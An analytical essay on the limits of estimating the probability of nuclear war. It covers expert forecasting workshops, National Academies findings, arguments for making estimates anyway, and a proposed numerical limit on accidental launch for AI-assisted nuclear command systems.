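Unlike an earthquake forecast, a warning of war can change the likelihood of the event, because governments respond to it. Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, suggested in early 2025 that even a rise from 5% to 15% in the chance of Russian nuclear use would be extremely serious. According to the Carnegie Endowment, he acknowledged that this concern was one reason the United States was reluctant to send Ukraine long-range weapons. If a warning leads to caution and no war follows, nobody can tell whether the warning was exaggerated or helped prevent a war.

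Even without this complication, checking the forecasts would take too long. If one forecaster puts the yearly risk at 1% and another at 0.1%, it would take about 330 years without a nuclear war for the evidence to favour the second by 20 to 1. A nuclear war next year would favour the first by 10 to 1, but that evidence would come too late to help prevent the war.

Secrecy also makes more ordinary forecasts slower to score. *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, a project of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) and Metaculus, includes a question on whether the United States or China will have put an artificial neural network into its nuclear command system before 2028. The organisers plan to judge the answer from public information in 2038. Forecasters would have to wait a decade for a score, which might still be wrong if the system remained secret.

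The Carnegie Endowment's workshops started from a specific crisis, which avoided some of the vagueness of long-term forecasts, but participants' estimates still differed by up to 20 orders of magnitude. The spread was so wide that the organisers could not tell whether crises with North Korea were more dangerous than those with Russia or China.

Participants also disagreed about what drives a war once someone has used a nuclear weapon. One participant in the North Korea workshop expected the four hypothetical crises to develop differently at first, but gave all four the same chance of further escalation after the first nuclear use. Another expected three of the four to begin almost the same way and then diverge. Averaging their estimates would hide their different theories of nuclear war.

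The Carnegie Endowment attributes these disagreements more to the subject than to the method, arguing that forecasting only revealed them. That is mostly fair, but the method probably contributed. Some participants had trouble with conditional probabilities, and the whole exercise took place in one day. The organisers also regret giving each workshop a different adversary, because they could not compare how three groups judged the same crises.

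### From a simulated crisis to a real one

Simulations with AI models can produce thousands of results, so they might seem to make up for the missing wars. But a model's rate of recommending nuclear use is only one of the numbers needed to estimate how much risk its advice adds:

added yearly risk = P(crisis) × P(leaders rely on the model) × P(model recommends nuclear use) × P(leaders follow the recommendation)

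Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The last one should include only leaders who would not otherwise have used nuclear weapons. The table fixes the model's rate at 2%, and the other figures are invented.

| Step | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| A serious nuclear crisis in a given year | 1% | 5% |
| Leaders rely on a language model for advice | 1% | 50% |
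| The model recommends nuclear use | 2% | 2% |
| Leaders follow the recommendation | 0.1% | 10% |
| All four | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 20,000 |

The high result is 25,000 times the low one, even though the table assumes perfect knowledge of the model. But published rates of nuclear use range from under 2% to 100%, depending on the model, the rules of the game and what the researchers counted. A rate from an invented crisis may also not apply to a real one, where officials would write the prompts and provide secret information.

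The formula also leaves out any good the advice might do. A leader planning a strike might drop the idea after reading a model's list of likely consequences. Researchers therefore do not know whether relying on a model would raise or lower the overall risk, let alone by how much.

The National Academies describe a similar difficulty with agent-based models, which are simulations whose actors follow rules set by a programmer. Weather forecasters can correct their simulations against the next day's weather, but almost no data exist for correcting a simulation of nuclear risk. Language models are more flexible than these actors, but running them a million times would still not show how often a real government would make the same choice.

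### What the National Academies found

The committee did not try to calculate a probability of nuclear war. It concluded in 2023 that there was little direct evidence on which to base one, and that the numerical result "may have little or no policy relevance". It was particularly concerned that officials would use such a figure without considering its uncertainty. It still saw value in the analysis itself, such as setting out scenarios and identifying which gaps in the evidence researchers could fill.

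The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) reports that US agencies often analyse narrow questions about threats, vulnerabilities and budgets, but that its committee found few attempts to assess the overall risk. The committee had held classified meetings over seven months. The main exception it found for nuclear war was a Strategic Command tool called Risk of Strategic Deterrence Failure.

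This tool is qualitative, so it does not produce a probability. Analysts update an assessment of each nuclear-armed adversary every day, and the head of Strategic Command sends a weekly summary to the defense secretary. The president received a direct briefing on it at least twice early in the war in Ukraine. But the committee found that the tool did not cover minor conflicts, accidental or inadvertent launches, or new technologies such as AI, so even the best-informed assessment the committee found would have missed much of what AI might change.

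Other agencies either did not know about the tool or dismissed it. The committee recommended sharing it more widely within the government and thought outside experts could review its general method. This would help find errors in the reasoning, but reviewers would still have no record of nuclear wars to test the method against.

### The case for making estimates anyway

Governments have to act without a reliable figure, and their actions imply beliefs about the risk. James Acton, a co-author of the Carnegie study, doubted in 2022 that it was worth estimating the likelihood of nuclear use. The war in Ukraine changed his mind. He noticed that American policy already depended on assumptions about Russian nuclear use, and argued that officials would do better to state them openly so that others could challenge them.

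His example is a Ukrainian attempt to retake Crimea. Someone who thought the attempt carried a 0.01% chance of Russian nuclear use could reasonably support arming Ukraine for it, while someone who put the chance at 10% could reasonably refuse. Even if both agreed that the weapons would increase the risk, they could still disagree about sending them, because their decisions depend on how large the risk is.

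Acton is right that officials cannot avoid such judgements, but that does not mean they have the information to make them well. If the experts' estimates run from 0.01% to 10%, an official can find support for either policy. Writing the estimates down would at least reveal this disagreement, and the official could then ask what each expert expects to happen. Acton remains doubtful about 50-year forecasts because the most dangerous route to nuclear use can change within months. Before the war he thought the main danger was direct NATO intervention, but he later came to see Crimea as the most likely cause of nuclear use.

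Rough estimates can be good enough for some decisions. Hellman told the National Academies' committee that even a range covering a factor of 100 could be useful to policymakers. Suppose that a better hotline would cost $10 million a year and prevent 1% of nuclear wars, each of which would kill 100 million people. If the yearly risk were 0.01%, the hotline would save an average of 100 lives a year, at $100,000 each. If the risk were 1%, it would save an average of 10,000 lives a year, at $1,000 each. The hotline would be a bargain in both cases, although the 1% reduction is also a guess.

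The same range would help much less in deciding whether to keep the option of launch on warning. Giving up that option would reduce the danger from false alarms but might make a surprise attack more tempting. The sizes of both effects are unknown, and a hundredfold uncertainty about each could easily reverse the conclusion.

Forecasters can also prove their skill on related events that happen more often, such as missile tests, border clashes and treaty withdrawals. The Carnegie Endowment notes that skilled geopolitical forecasters can usually distinguish events with a 10% chance from events with a 1% chance. This is a good reason to prefer their estimates of whether a crisis will start, but a weaker reason to trust their estimates of what a leader would do after losing an army, because they have had no practice on such questions.

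*U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Hu, Kamel and Story, 2026) reports forecasts that combine the two kinds of question. Experts gave a 1.3% chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and China by 2030. Their estimate was 3.4% if the United States deployed nuclear weapons in the region and 1.1% if it did not. These figures imply about a 9% chance of such a deployment, and events by 2030 will provide some evidence about that forecast. The threefold difference in risk is harder to check. It also does not show that deployment would raise the risk, because worsening relations could lead to both deployment and a nuclear exchange.

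### What risk analysis can still do

A comparison between two options can be sound even if the total risk is unknown. Software that halved the number of serious false alarms and changed nothing else would halve the risk of war from such alarms, however likely leaders were to believe one and launch. Testers would still have to check that nothing else changed.

Comparisons become harder when an option reduces one danger and adds another. If the same software created a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of war through hacking, it would be worth having with an original false-alarm risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, but not with one of 1 in 1,000,000. The National Academies consider relative risks easier to communicate and often more useful than absolute ones, but caution that calculating them generally requires starting from an absolute value.

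Analysts can make more reliable estimates for parts of the system that they can test. The committee's examples include whether messages in the command system get through as intended, how reliable the weapons are, and how often a radiation detector at a border misses its target or gives a false alarm. For AI, evaluators could measure how often a warning model misses simulated launches, or how often a crew notices that someone has fed the model false data. These measurements give conditional probabilities. For example, engineers can estimate the chance that a backup link works if the main one fails, without knowing how likely an attack on the main link is.

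An analysis can also show which step towards war is most worth preventing. The Carnegie Endowment used its participants' estimates to calculate how much the chance of a nuclear attack on a US state would fall if the chance of one step fell by 1%. If every route to such an attack passed through that step, the chance of an attack would also fall by 1%. If many routes bypassed the step, the chance would fall by less, and the step would be less worth preventing.

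By this measure, the most valuable steps to prevent were late ones: the US using nuclear weapons after an adversary had done so, and then the adversary attacking a US state. The rankings were fairly consistent across the three workshops, even though participants disagreed widely about the probabilities. This is partly a result of the method, which measured every step by its effect on the last stage and required estimates only for moves from one stage to the next. When the organisers asked for practical ways to make the late steps less likely, participants struggled to think of any.

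An earlier step, putting nuclear forces on alert, looked easier to influence. The participants' estimates implied a 40% to 45% chance that an adversary that went on nuclear alert would do so before another 100 people had died. Governments have experienced nuclear alerts, so they have some evidence about what causes and ends them. The Carnegie Endowment therefore suggests that preventing early alerts deserves more attention. This conclusion is tentative but doesn't depend on knowing the overall chance of war.

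The study also recommends that leaders who receive a forecast in a crisis ask for the range of individual estimates behind it, and ask each adviser how they expect the war to escalate. Two advisers who both say 5% may be worried about different events that would call for different precautions.

### A maximum probability of accidental launch

Some researchers want to use a probability as a safety standard. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, a War on the Rocks article, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose that nuclear-armed states agree on a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch, such as 1 in 10 million a year. They object that the promise to keep a human in the loop specifies one feature of a system but not how safe the system has to be.

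They take the idea from nuclear power. American regulators used to list the safety features a reactor had to have, but came to rely more on specifying the results it had to achieve. The regulators explain the difference with a parachute. A rule can require it to open above 5,000 feet and leave the designer to choose between a rip-cord and an automatic device. In 1986 the regulators set a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation.

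Saltini and Pan would use event trees for nuclear command. An analyst might start with an AI model that falsely reports a missile attack, then estimate the chance that other systems fail to correct the error and the chance that operators fail to check the original sensor data. Multiplying these gives the risk from that one error. If the total for all such errors exceeded the limit, the state would have to remove AI from some functions or strengthen the safeguards.

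A state could not show that it met the limit just by running the system and waiting. Under the same rule that limits a false-alarm rate, it would need about 30 million years of operation without an accidental launch to be 95% confident that the rate of such launches is below 1 in 10 million a year. If nine states each ran an identical system, they would still need more than 3 million years. Any important software update would restart the count, because the updated system might fail in new ways. The world's 77 years without a nuclear war support an upper bound of only 3.8% a year, which is 380,000 times the proposed limit.

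Testing the safeguards separately is more practical, up to a point. Suppose that one false report of an attack occurs each year and that each of three safeguards misses 1 in 250 false reports. If their failures are independent, all three will miss the same one about once in 16 million years, which is within the limit. Testers could show that one safeguard was this good with about 750 consecutive trials without a failure.

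But those tests would not show that the failures are independent. If a single cause, such as a corrupted data feed, defeated all three safeguards together once in 100,000 years, the system's failure rate would be 100 times the limit. It would take about 300,000 trials of all three safeguards together without a failure to rule out a shared failure that common, and about 30 million to show that shared failures stayed within the limit. Engineers can look for shared causes in the design, but they cannot be sure they have found them all.

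One of the safeguards is also a person, and nobody can put a president through thousands of realistic nuclear alarms the way reactor engineers can test a valve. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that the method deals poorly with human and organisational failures, which is why nuclear power regulators still require several layers of protection. They also accept that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, but they think trying would still be worthwhile because it would show how little the promise of human control guarantees.

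The limit would be most useful for rejecting bad designs. Suppose crews in drills accept 5% of false warnings, and one false warning a year reaches them. The remaining safeguards would then have to fail less than once in 500,000 times. If the designers could not make a plausible case for that, the state would have good reason not to build the system. A result below the limit would be much weaker evidence in favor of building it, because one overlooked cause could make the calculation wrong by a factor of a thousand.

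A numerical limit would also not cover a leader who deliberately started a nuclear war, or a conventional strike that the other side mistook for an attack on its nuclear forces. If the United States and China adopted such a limit, as Saltini and Pan recommend, each would have to trust the other's calculations, because sharing the figures behind them would reveal where a country's command system was most likely to fail.
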